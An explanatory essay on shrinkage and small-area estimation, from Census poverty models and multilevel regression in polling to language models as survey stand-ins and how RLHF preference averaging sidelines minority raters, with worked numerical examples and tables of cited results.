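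The new estimates could be checked in a few places that had held special censuses, which collect data from everyone and so come close to measuring true income. Fay says that the limited data supported the decision to use the estimates, and the 1979 paper reported smaller average errors for them than for either the sample figures or the county averages. The check was small, but it tested the model against an outside measurement rather than its own assumptions, which is rare for places of this size. The Bureau adopted the estimates for places with fewer than 500 people and also used them in place of the direct estimates for places with 500 to 999.

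Although the model was designed to cope with small samples, Herriot, one of its inventors, also persuaded the Bureau to sample a larger fraction of people in small places in the 1980 census.

### Official poverty figures today

The Census Bureau uses Fay–Herriot models to estimate poverty and income for every US county each year. Before this program, the only source for most counties was the census, once every ten years. The American Community Survey now runs continuously, but the Bureau publishes single-year direct estimates only for areas with at least 65,000 people. Direct estimates for smaller counties combine five years of data, so they are slow to show a recession.

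The Department of Education uses the figures to distribute funds under Title I, a program for schools with many children from low-income families. For 2024, the Census Bureau (2026) estimated that poverty rates ranged from 3.8% to 55.7% across 3,143 counties, with a median of 13.2%. The 2025 estimates are due on December 10, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Release 2025 Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates* (2026).

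The Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* explains the method:

1. Take the survey's direct estimate of the number of poor people in each county for that year, including counties too small for the Bureau to publish it.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this number from tax returns that show an income below the poverty line, the number of people receiving food assistance, the population, the total number of people on tax returns, and the number of poor people in the 2000 census.
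3. Combine the prediction with the direct estimate, using the weights derived above.
4. Scale the county figures so that they add up to a separate estimate for the state.

The model uses the logarithms of all the numbers, partly because the number of poor people in a county ranges from almost none to more than a million. Without logarithms, a few huge counties would dominate the regression.

Suppose the survey estimate for a county is 2,000 poor people, the regression predicts 1,500, and γ, the weight on the survey estimate, is 0.25. Taking the weighted average of the logarithms and converting back gives about 1,612. If the county figures for the state add up to 980,000 but the state estimate is 1,000,000, the Bureau multiplies every county's figure by about 1.02, which raises this county's to about 1,645.

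When the sample in a county includes no poor children, the direct estimate gets no weight and the result depends entirely on the regression. The model also can't use these counties to fit the regression, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A county where the survey finds no poor children in 50 families probably has less child poverty than one where it finds ten, but the method treats the first county as if the survey had reached nobody there. The regression estimates could therefore be slightly too high for small, prosperous counties.

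The Bureau publishes a 90% confidence interval with each estimate and warns that counties close together in a ranking may not really differ. The intervals allow for errors in the regression as well as in the survey, but they still depend on the model being about right.

Statisticians have also extended the method to borrow from other years. Fay worked on estimates of crime in US states, based on a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims, with the number of crimes recorded by police as auxiliary information. Police records leave out unreported crimes, but they can still help if states with more recorded crime also tend to have more crime in the survey.

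One version of the crime model splits each state's group effect into a permanent part and a part that changes gradually. If a state is above its prediction year after year, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the model can give the state's own data more weight than it could with one year of data. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published results in 2015 and 2021. Fay notes that the relation between police records and the survey may change over time, which would make old data misleading.

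### Models of individual records

A Fay–Herriot model sees one direct estimate per group. A unit-level model uses the record of each sampled person, household or farm:

outcome = prediction from the unit's own characteristics + group effect + individual variation

Statisticians first used a model of this kind in 1988 to estimate how much land in Iowa counties was planted with corn and soybeans. A sample of farmers reported their crops, while satellite images gave a rougher measurement of all the land.

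Suppose that in one county the satellite finds an average of 100 hectares of corn per farm. The survey includes only three of these farms, which happen to be small and average 80 hectares by satellite. Across all counties, the best prediction of a farmer's report is 5 + 1.1 × the satellite figure. The three farmers should then report 93 hectares on average, but they report 99. The 6-hectare difference could be a feature of the county or just chance.

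The same kind of weight divides the 6 hectares between these explanations:

γ = variance between counties / (variance between counties + variance between farms / number of farms)

With a variance of 100 between counties and 300 between farms in the same county, γ is 100 / (100 + 300/3), or 0.5. The estimated county effect is therefore 3 hectares. For the average farm in the county, the model predicts 5 + 1.1 × 100 + 3, or 118 hectares. The direct estimate was lower, at 99 hectares, because the sample contained small farms.

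A Fay–Herriot model could also correct this with a good regression on county averages, but individual records show more precisely how the satellite figure relates to the crop. Using those records requires access to them, which may be restricted because they are confidential, and a correct description of how the sample was chosen. If the survey deliberately selects more large farms, for example, an ordinary direct estimate can adjust for this with weights, and a Fay–Herriot model that uses the weighted estimate includes the adjustment. A unit-level model that leaves out farm size may stay wrong even with a large sample.

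### Predicting every kind of person

Opinion researchers use a unit-level method called multilevel regression with poststratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little developed in 1997 to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls.

Dividing people by 50 states, two sexes, four age groups and five levels of education gives 2,000 cells. A poll of 1,500 people must leave at least 500 of these cells empty and will have only one or two people in many others, so it cannot provide a reliable direct estimate for every cell.

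The multilevel regression instead predicts the rate in each cell from parts that many cells share. A simple version is

log-odds of support = a + sex effect + age effect + education effect + state effect

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the fraction in favor divided by the fraction against. The model shrinks the effects within each set. A state with five respondents gets an effect close to the one expected for states like it, perhaps based on past election results, while a state with 200 keeps more of its own. The prediction for young graduates in Wyoming borrows from young graduates elsewhere and from other people in Wyoming, even if the poll reached no young graduates there.

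This simple version assumes that age makes the same difference to the log-odds in every state. More complex versions let that difference vary by state and shrink the variation too.

The second step, poststratification, weights each cell by the number of people it contains in the population:

estimate for an area = sum over cells of (census count × predicted rate) / sum of census counts

Suppose a town has 40,000 adults under 40 and 60,000 older ones, and the model predicts that 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group support a proposal. The estimate for the town is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%. If a poll reached 20 younger and 80 older people who answered as predicted, the plain average of their responses would be 36%.

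The method can correct very lopsided samples. Gelman and three co-authors used it to study the 2012 US presidential election with a survey of Xbox players. The respondents were 93% male and 65% under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The corrected estimates agreed with those from large representative polls. In the 2017 UK general election, the polling company YouGov used the method and correctly predicted the winner in 93% of constituencies. Many seats are safe for one party and therefore easy to predict, but YouGov did this without running a separate poll in each constituency.

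Poststratification corrects only for the characteristics that define the cells. In the example, if the younger people the poll reaches are mostly those who follow politics closely, and 70% of them support the proposal instead of 60%, the town's estimate rises by 4 points. The Xbox survey succeeded because a few recorded characteristics captured most of the difference in voting between players and other voters. It would probably have done much worse on another question, such as how people spend their evenings.

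The method also needs correct counts of the people in each cell. If the census missed 5% of the town's younger adults, the estimate would fall only from 42% to 41.6%. If it missed 18%, the share that the 2023 count missed in Montevideo's poorest areas, the estimate would be 40.6%. Undercounts affect estimated numbers of people more than percentages. Even the 5% undercount would leave out 1,200 of the town's 42,000 supporters, however well the model predicted each cell.

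Some cells may have no population count. Pollsters can use only characteristics that both the poll and the population data record, and they need a count for each combination of those characteristics, such as the number of women over 65 without a degree in each district. If the 2030 census dropped its questions on race, it would supply no counts for cells defined by race.

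## When shrinkage hides an unusual group

If a small group really is different, shrinkage makes it look more like the others than it is. The estimate moves furthest when the group has the least data.

In the test example from the previous section, 12 of 20 people in a group passed, the regression predicted 80%, and the combined estimate was 75%. If the group resembles the others and the sample was unlucky, 75% is a sensible estimate. But if the group's true pass rate is 60%, the direct estimate was right and shrinkage introduced an error of 15 points. The 20 results are the same in both cases. The 20-point gap between the direct estimate and the regression's prediction isn't strong evidence that the group is unusual, because with samples this small, about one group in nine would show a gap at least that large if the model were correct.

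### How far off the estimate is

The combined estimate gives the direct estimate a weight of γ and the prediction a weight of 1 − γ. The direct estimate is right on average, so all the bias comes from the prediction:

bias = (1 − γ) × (prediction − true value)

Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the group's expected squared error, where d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate:

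(1 − γ)² × (prediction − true value)² + γ² × d

The direct estimate alone has an expected squared error of d. Substituting γ = σ² / (σ² + d), where σ² is the variance of true values around their predictions, shows that shrinkage does worse than the direct estimate when

(prediction − true value)² > d + 2σ²

In the example, d is 0.012 and σ² is 0.004, so shrinkage hurts any group whose true pass rate is more than about 14 points from its prediction. The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, on a group with a true rate of 60% and a prediction of 80%.

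| People sampled | Bias from shrinkage | Typical error of the direct estimate | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias is largest with five people, but the direct estimate is so noisy at that size that shrinkage still helps. With eight or more people, the direct estimate is more accurate for this group. Shrinkage increases the typical error most, in relative terms, at around 60 to 100 people, where it makes the error about two-thirds larger.

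The typical error of 5.5 points that the previous section gave for a group of 20 is an average over all groups. If the true values follow a normal distribution around their predictions, only about 2.5% of groups of that size are more than 14 points from their predictions, and the others gain from shrinkage on average. But σ² comes from all the groups together, so a few very unusual groups among hundreds of ordinary ones hardly change it.

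### Regularized training does the same thing

Developers often add a penalty on large parameter values to the training loss. Suppose a model predicts a number for each person by adding a group's departure, δ, to a shared prediction, m. With squared loss and a penalty of strength λ, training chooses δ to minimize

sum over the group's n examples of (outcome − m − δ)² + λ × δ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives n × (group average − m − δ) = λ × δ, and therefore

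δ = n / (n + λ) × (group average − m)

With λ = 50, a group with 25 examples keeps a third of its observed departure, one with 250 keeps 83%, and one with 2,500 keeps 98%.

The fraction n / (n + λ) is another way to write γ, as the formulas in Datta and Ghosh's *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) show. If individual outcomes in a group have variance s², then d = s²/n and γ = n / (n + λ), where λ = s²/σ². In the test example, λ is 0.24 / 0.004, or 60.

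Statisticians estimate λ from how much groups differ, but developers usually pick the value that gives the best average result on held-out data, and a small group has little effect on that average. Many also minimize the mean loss instead of the sum, which makes the effective λ equal to the penalty strength times the number of examples in the whole dataset. With a penalty strength of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the effective λ is 100, so a group with 100 examples keeps half its departure. If the developer adds 10,000 examples from other groups and leaves the penalty strength unchanged, the group keeps only a third.

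A neural network has no separate parameter for each group, so the formula is only a rough guide for networks. A strong penalty can even help a small group by stopping the network from memorizing examples, as Sagawa and colleagues found when they combined a strong penalty with worst-group training.

### Limiting how far an estimate can move

The direct estimate is right on average, so an estimate that always stays within 7 points of it has a bias of at most 7 points. Efron and Morris applied this idea to their 18 baseball players by shrinking each batting average as before, but only up to a maximum distance.

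Capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors cut the highest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, while keeping 80% of the expected overall improvement. The same cap would stop the estimate for the 20 test-takers at about 67% instead of 75%.

The cap raised the estimate for Roberto Clemente, the unusually good hitter, from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But it lowered Thurman Munson's from .244 to .218, and he went on to hit .316, so the largest error in the group got worse. A cap limits how far shrinkage can move a direct estimate, whether that estimate is accurate or misleading. It didn't reliably reduce the players' total squared error either. A looser cap lowered the total from 5.01 to about 4.5, but the 0.68 cap raised it to about 5.8, which was still far less than without shrinkage.

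### Estimates that spread too little

Even when each shrunken estimate is the best guess for its group, the estimates as a set are too similar. Their variance is γ × σ², while the true values have a variance of σ². With γ = 0.25, their standard deviation is half that of the true values.

Shrinkage matters when someone uses the estimates to find groups in trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 20 people, and a program will help every group whose true pass rate is more than 10 points below its prediction. If the true values follow a normal distribution, about 57 groups qualify. The direct estimates would select about 215, mostly by chance, and the shrunken estimates would select about one. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* notes that US states at one extreme may get bad publicity or miss out on extra funds, and that a large range prompts calls for action.

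The statisticians Thomas Louis and Malay Ghosh developed a method that requires the estimates, as a set, to have the right mean and variance. In this example, their correction replaces the weight of 0.25 on the direct estimate with its square root, 0.5. The group with 12 passes out of 20 then gets an estimate of 70%, and about 57 groups fall below the program's limit. That is about the right number, but some of the groups are the wrong ones. The correction also raises the expected squared error by a third, from 0.003 to 0.004.

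*Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that this correction can work poorly when the true values are skewed, because it matches only their mean and variance. If most groups are close to their predictions and a few are far below, the correction spreads out the estimates for all the groups instead of identifying those few.

### Allowing for rare exceptions

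The standard model assumes that group effects follow a normal distribution, in which very large departures from the mean almost never happen. It therefore shrinks every departure by the same fraction if the sample sizes are equal. A model with a heavier-tailed prior (the distribution it assumes before seeing a group's data) allows for occasional large departures, so it can shrink small ones a lot and large ones only a little.

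Suppose 19 out of 20 groups typically differ from their predictions by about 6 points, as before, but one in 20 typically differs by 20 points. If the prediction for a group is 80% and 8 of its 20 people pass, the estimate is 60%, compared with 70% under the normal model. If 12 pass, it is 74% instead of 75%. The heavier tail helps when a group's difference from its prediction is clearly more than chance, but does almost nothing when the difference could easily be noise.

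Drug trials are a good test because a drug may work for most patients but not for a subgroup. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug worked overall but did nothing for a subgroup with 30% of the patients.

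The logarithm of the hazard ratio measures the drug's effect. The hazard ratio compares how quickly treated and untreated patients get worse. A logarithm of zero means no effect, and a negative one means a benefit. Some methods handled one patient characteristic at a time with a normal prior, and others handled all of them together with a heavy-tailed prior. The table covers the subgroup in which the drug has no effect.

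| Method | Bias | Typical error | 95% intervals that contain the truth | How often this subgroup looked worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.00 | 0.20 | 95% | 51% |
| One characteristic, least shrinkage | −0.09 | 0.22 | 93% | 63% |
| One characteristic, most shrinkage | −0.22 | 0.28 | 82% | 67% |
| All characteristics, most shrinkage | −0.24 | 0.31 | 73% | 65% |
| Overall effect used for everyone | −0.39 | 0.41 | 15% | – |

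A bias of −0.24 makes a useless drug seem to reduce the hazard by about 21%. Every form of shrinkage gave a larger typical error for this subgroup than using no shrinkage, as the formula for unusual groups predicts. Yet shrinkage was better at picking out the subgroup, probably because smaller subgroups often have extreme results by chance, and shrinkage pulls those back more than the results of a subgroup with 300 patients.

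So a doctor should probably use the shrunken estimates to decide which subgroup deserves another trial, but shouldn't rely on them alone to judge whether the drug works in that subgroup. In both of the paper's simulations, shrinkage reduced the typical error over all subgroups, by 8 to 43%. The heavy-tailed prior helped only slightly. The model using it identified the subgroup in 65% of runs, compared with 62% for the same kind of model with a normal prior.

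In a real trial, nobody knows which case they are in. Wolbers and colleagues reanalyzed a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment had an overall hazard ratio of 0.66. Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 of the 245 events, the direct estimate was 1.17 (confidence interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. The shrunken estimates all suggested a benefit, but ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the method and the prior. With so few events, the result depends largely on the choice of prior.

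### Better predictions, and tests against known opinion

Better auxiliary information reduces the bias by bringing the prediction closer to the group's true rate. If another variable lowers the prediction for the 20 test-takers from 80% to 65%, and their true rate is 60%, the bias falls from 15 points to less than 4 with γ unchanged.

Tests of multilevel regression with poststratification (MrP) show how much its estimates depend on the prediction. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes MrP as the standard approach in political science for estimating opinion in states and smaller areas. To test it, researchers combine many polls that asked the same question until they have enough answers to treat the result for each area as the truth. They then apply MrP to a small sample and compare its estimates with those results.

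In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) examined estimates of state opinion from surveys of about 1,500 people. They concluded that the method's performance varies widely, and that estimates from a single survey are hard to judge without knowing the true values. The successes with Xbox players and British constituencies therefore don't guarantee good results on another question.

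According to *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), the method works best when area-level information predicts opinion well and opinion varies a lot between areas relative to variation within them. The second condition means that λ is small, so there is little shrinkage.

*Multivariate MRP* (2025) reports that, in samples of 2,000, the usual method made the share of political independents look too similar from place to place. The method relies on the Democratic vote in each area, which predicts the shares of Democrats and Republicans well but the share of independents very poorly. Someone looking only at the party estimates would have had no reason to expect the problem with independents.

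Uncertainty intervals may not reveal the problem. In simulations with a wrong outcome model, *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) found that subgroup estimates became too similar and their intervals excluded the true value too often. Adding each person's estimated chance of being in the survey helped, but the interval for people aged 45 to 54 still contained the true value in only 60% of runs.

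### Checking for too much shrinkage

When the true values are unknown, researchers have to judge a model using the survey itself. One obvious check, comparing the model's estimates with the direct estimates from the same data, is misleading. It favors models that shrink too little, because a model would match the direct estimates best by copying them, noise included.

The other way is to remove one area, predict it from the rest, and compare the prediction with the area's direct estimate. *On cross-validation for small area estimators* (Dong and Li, 2026) shows that this favors models that shrink too much. Removing an area's data worsens a good model's estimate, because the model uses those data, but barely changes the estimate from a model that shrinks almost everything to the national average.

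In all 50 simulated surveys based on women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, leaving out one area at a time favored a model with far too much shrinkage over a reasonable one.

Their alternative keeps every area in the training data:

1. Divide the households in each local cluster of the survey into five parts.
2. Fit the model to four parts and compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. Repeat this for each part.
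3. Correct the average squared difference for noise in the held-out estimates and for the fact that both sets of households come from the same survey.
4. Compare the scores of two models, and call the result inconclusive if the difference is smaller than a bound on the remaining bias.

This ranked the reasonable model above the bad one in all 50 surveys. When Dong and Li compared two reasonable models, the overall result was inconclusive every time, which is more accurate than naming a winner when the survey can't distinguish them.

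In the real Zambian survey, the overall comparison between those two models was again inconclusive. But in Lusaka and Copperbelt, one model shrank the estimates noticeably more, and the difference was large enough to matter. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have missed this. The method needs some data from each area, and Dong and Li leave open what to do when many areas have none.

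### Language models as survey respondents

If a group has no respondents, γ is zero and the bias is the entire gap between the prediction and the truth. Some researchers now use language models to make that prediction.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on about 3,200 questions from a large US survey panel. The models learned to predict what fraction of a group chose each answer, given the question and a description of the group, such as people living in the South. Each of 22 groups supplied the same number of training examples.

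On questions about new topics, this reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by 32–46% compared with the best earlier methods. Distance here is how far along the answer scale the predictions would have to move to match the real answers. The best model's distance was 0.094, compared with 0.178 for giving every answer the same probability and 0.031 between repeated samples of the human respondents.

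The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data. Training one small model closed about 47% of the gap between its original predictions and the human limit for the 22 training groups, and about 45% for four age groups left out of training. This is good evidence that a model can transfer what it learns about some groups to others.

But these age groups were an easy case. People of every age had presumably answered the training questions, even though the answers weren't broken down by age, and the web contains plenty of text about what young and old Americans think. A small religious community with unusual views would be a much harder test. Suh and colleagues leave open whether the models can predict the opinions of people who share several characteristics, such as older Black conservatives, or follow changes in opinion over time.

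Language models can also exaggerate the differences between groups, which shrinkage doesn't do. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 economic questions as individual members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, as shrinkage would. Models trained further as assistants inflated the differences to about twice their real size, which fits earlier findings that such models act out stereotypes. A statistician can correct estimates that are known to be too close together, but the right correction for a language model depends on how developers trained it.

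The assistant versions generally did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them directly for the percentages instead of having them play respondents. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only this way, was the most accurate. It put about 14% of the answers in the wrong category, compared with 27% for an equal split across the categories. The researchers couldn't test whether the largest base models simulate respondents well, because developers don't release those models.

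A model can also match people's answers to single questions without matching how their opinions on different questions are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a small model with people from ten groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. One version received a description of the group, and the other was trained on Reddit posts by its members. The Reddit version was closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. It did worse for older people and people in the Middle East, perhaps because Reddit has few of them.

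The researchers then checked whether groups that scored higher on one question also scored higher on others, as they did in the real survey. They compared the whole pattern of correlations with the human one, where 1 is a perfect match. The Reddit version scored 0.09 and the version with descriptions scored 0.16, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 when compared with each other. Both versions reproduced the pattern poorly, and the Reddit version was slightly worse even though its single answers were better. Williams and colleagues also found that descriptions made the simulated members of a group too alike, while the Reddit version often made them disagree too much.

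All these tests required real answers from the groups, which researchers lack when they most want a prediction. Even a small survey would help. A survey of 50 randomly chosen members would have a standard error of about 7 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, which is enough to detect a 20-point error in a prediction, but not a 5-point one.

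## Averaging people's preferences in model training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual version trains one reward model for everyone, so each answer gets a single score even when raters disagree about it.

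### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A, which is short and direct, and 20% prefer answer B, which is longer and has more caveats. Nothing in the prompt shows which kind of person is asking. If the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability p, its average loss is

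−0.8 × log p − 0.2 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.8, where the gap between the rewards is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The rewards therefore preserve the split exactly.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, for any pair of answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one equals the fraction of raters who chose it. The paper calls this "majority voting", but the rewards also reflect the size of the minority, not just which answer won. The prediction is still much worse for the minority. If 80% of raters choose A, it is off by 20 percentage points for someone who always prefers A and by 80 for someone who always prefers B.

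The rewards don't preserve who disagreed or why. The same gap of 1.39 could come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from one group in which everyone picks A 80% of the time. Similarly, a shared reward model can't distinguish an even split from general indifference. With enough ratings of a pair, it can distinguish full agreement from an even split, because agreement produces a large gap and an even split produces none. Gârbacea (2026) argues that it can't, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*.

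### From scores to answers

The minority mostly disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the language model against the rewards. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

probability of an answer ∝ (starting model's probability) × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. The rewards differ by log 4, so the trained model favors A by a ratio of 4^(1/β). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the ratio is 4^10, or about a million to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same solution.

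| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A if β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the model always gives the answer with the highest reward. A majority of one person would then be enough to decide which answer the model gives every time.

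A minority's answer can also disappear because the starting model rarely gives it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that an answer the starting model almost never gives will still almost never appear after training, and reports this effect in two small models. If the starting model gives B 1% of the time, then even with β = 1, the trained model gives it only 0.25% of the time. This could disadvantage people whose way of writing is rare on the web, even if many of the raters write that way.

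To fix this, Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the usual penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. Each part has its own strength, so a developer can increase variety without tying the model more closely to its starting behavior. At one setting, a starting model with no preference between A and B ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. In their experiments, though, a compromise between this setting and ordinary training worked best.

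### Do small groups lose, or different ones?

In the 80/20 example, the people who prefer B do not get it because their group is small and its preference differs from the majority's. An equally small group that preferred A would get A.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested averaging on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters and 20 prompts. One group of raters preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and a third technical and formal ones. They sorted the comparisons into three clusters without using the true groups, then compared one shared reward model with three separate ones. The reward models were simple, and they trained them on comparisons from three-quarters of the raters and tested them on the rest.

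| Group, as the paper labels it | Accuracy with a shared reward | Accuracy with separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. But each group had 20 raters, so there was no majority. The overall accuracies are consistent with a test set of six raters from the "majority" and five and four from the other groups. If so, the "majority" supplied the fewest raters for training. The study shows that averaging can harm groups with conflicting tastes, but not that small groups do worse than large ones. Each group also had only around 80 test comparisons, and the shared model did slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned very little about any group's preferences.

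In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on two datasets of preferences from real raters. They measured the model's preference margin, which is how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, it makes the answer a rater chose than the one the rater rejected. In both datasets, the margins tended to be lower for raters whose level of education was rare in the data, a pattern that could not be seen in the average over all comparisons.

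The link with group size is real, but it could have several causes. Raters with a rare level of education might have different tastes, weaker preferences, or less consistent ones. The evaluation also used only 425 randomly chosen comparisons per dataset, so a group that supplied 2% of them would have had eight or nine comparisons.

MixDPO, the method the paper introduces, lets preference strength vary between comparisons instead of fixing it at one value. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the average margin across groups in one dataset. A judge model rated the trained model's answers better than those of its starting point 59.6% or 62.3% of the time, depending on the version of MixDPO, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. On another dataset, the version that did best on the first had a win rate of only 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary DPO. Imai and colleagues note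 that their method models how strongly people prefer an answer but assumes a shared view of which answer is better. It can therefore reduce the pressure toward answer A for a group that prefers B, but it can't give that group its own ranking.

Group size alone doesn't determine whose opinions a finished reward model favors. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was fairly similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). People with incomes under $30,000 and people who chose "Other" as their political party were consistently matched better than some religious groups and people with more extreme views. Describing a group in the prompt did not move the scores toward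 that group's opinions.

### One scale for 1,394 raters

To study disagreement, researchers need to know which ratings come from the same person, and many preference datasets don't record this. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from language models. Most of these people then held live conversations with some of 21 models and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Each score is linked to the rater's anonymous profile. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, some of them about values or controversial topics. The raters got no instructions about what makes an answer good.

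PRISM includes samples designed to match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. For other countries, it has only small numbers of English-speaking online workers, so it can show that people disagree but not what most people in Kenya or Chile prefer.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM to test whether shrinkage improves reward models. Some people rarely give a score below 60, while others rarely give one above it. A single conversion from rewards to scores fits neither. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's choices, and then fitted a line for each rater:

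predicted score = offset + slope × reward

The offset is high for a generous rater, and the slope is high for one who spreads scores widely. Raj then moved each rater's offset and slope toward the average, using weights calculated as in small-area estimation.

Raj tested this on 1,394 raters with between 6 and 144 scores each, always predicting scores left out of the fit.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
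|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one shared line. Most of this came from adjusting the offsets, which account for some people giving higher scores than others. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from shrinkage fell to 5.9% when Raj predicted scores in conversations that the fit had not used. Even the best method is off by about 23 points, so most of the variation has nothing to do with how people use the scale.

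Raj's estimates imply that a rater's own offset gets a weight of about n / (n + 4.8), where n is the rater's number of scores. A rater with five scores therefore keeps about half of their observed difference from the average. In practice, shrinkage did worse than the shared line at around three scores per rater and better from five onward. Separate lines needed about 20 scores per rater to match the shared line.

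Shrinkage helped 71.9% of the raters and hurt 28.1%. It changes the estimates most for people with few scores, which matters if they mostly come from small groups. Adjusting by group instead of by person would not have worked here. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear relation to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the differences in offsets.

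In a separate test, shrinkage more than doubled the error for Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B, and reduced it for two other models. That test used a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, and treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and length, as if they were five raters. It therefore didn't involve disagreement between people. On PRISM, shrinkage helped all three reward models that Raj tried.

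### Why a new scale can't change the order

Shrinkage did not improve accuracy at predicting which answer a rater preferred. Accuracy was 68.34% with both the shared line and the adjusted ones, and Raj proves that it had to be the same. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The predicted scores are 70 and 60 for a generous rater with an offset of 50 and a slope of 10, and 26 and 23 for a stricter rater with an offset of 20 and a slope of 3. A scores higher for both, as it would for any rater with a positive slope.

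A negative slope would put B ahead, but it would also reverse every other pair, including those where the rater agrees with everyone else. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero. To predict that someone prefers caveats in medical answers and directness in recipes, a model needs to score the answers differently for that person rather than rescale existing scores.

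Better scales can still matter for training, because many training methods use the size of rewards as well as their order. Raj also relabeled the comparisons with the adjusted rewards and trained new models on them, which raised accuracy for unseen raters by 9 to 13 points. But if each comparison comes from one rater, the adjustment doesn't change its order, so I suspect most of this gain came from replacing noisy human choices with the reward model's more consistent ones.

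### Remedies that can change the order

The table shows how often people get the answer they prefer under four policies, again assuming that 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B.

| The model gives | People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| A 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| A half of the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
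| Each person's preferred answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that matches the population's split still fails the minority four times out of five, because its answers don't depend on who is asking, and most of its B answers go to people who don't want them. Giving each answer half of the time is the worst-group solution. Only the last policy serves both groups fully, and it requires information about the user.

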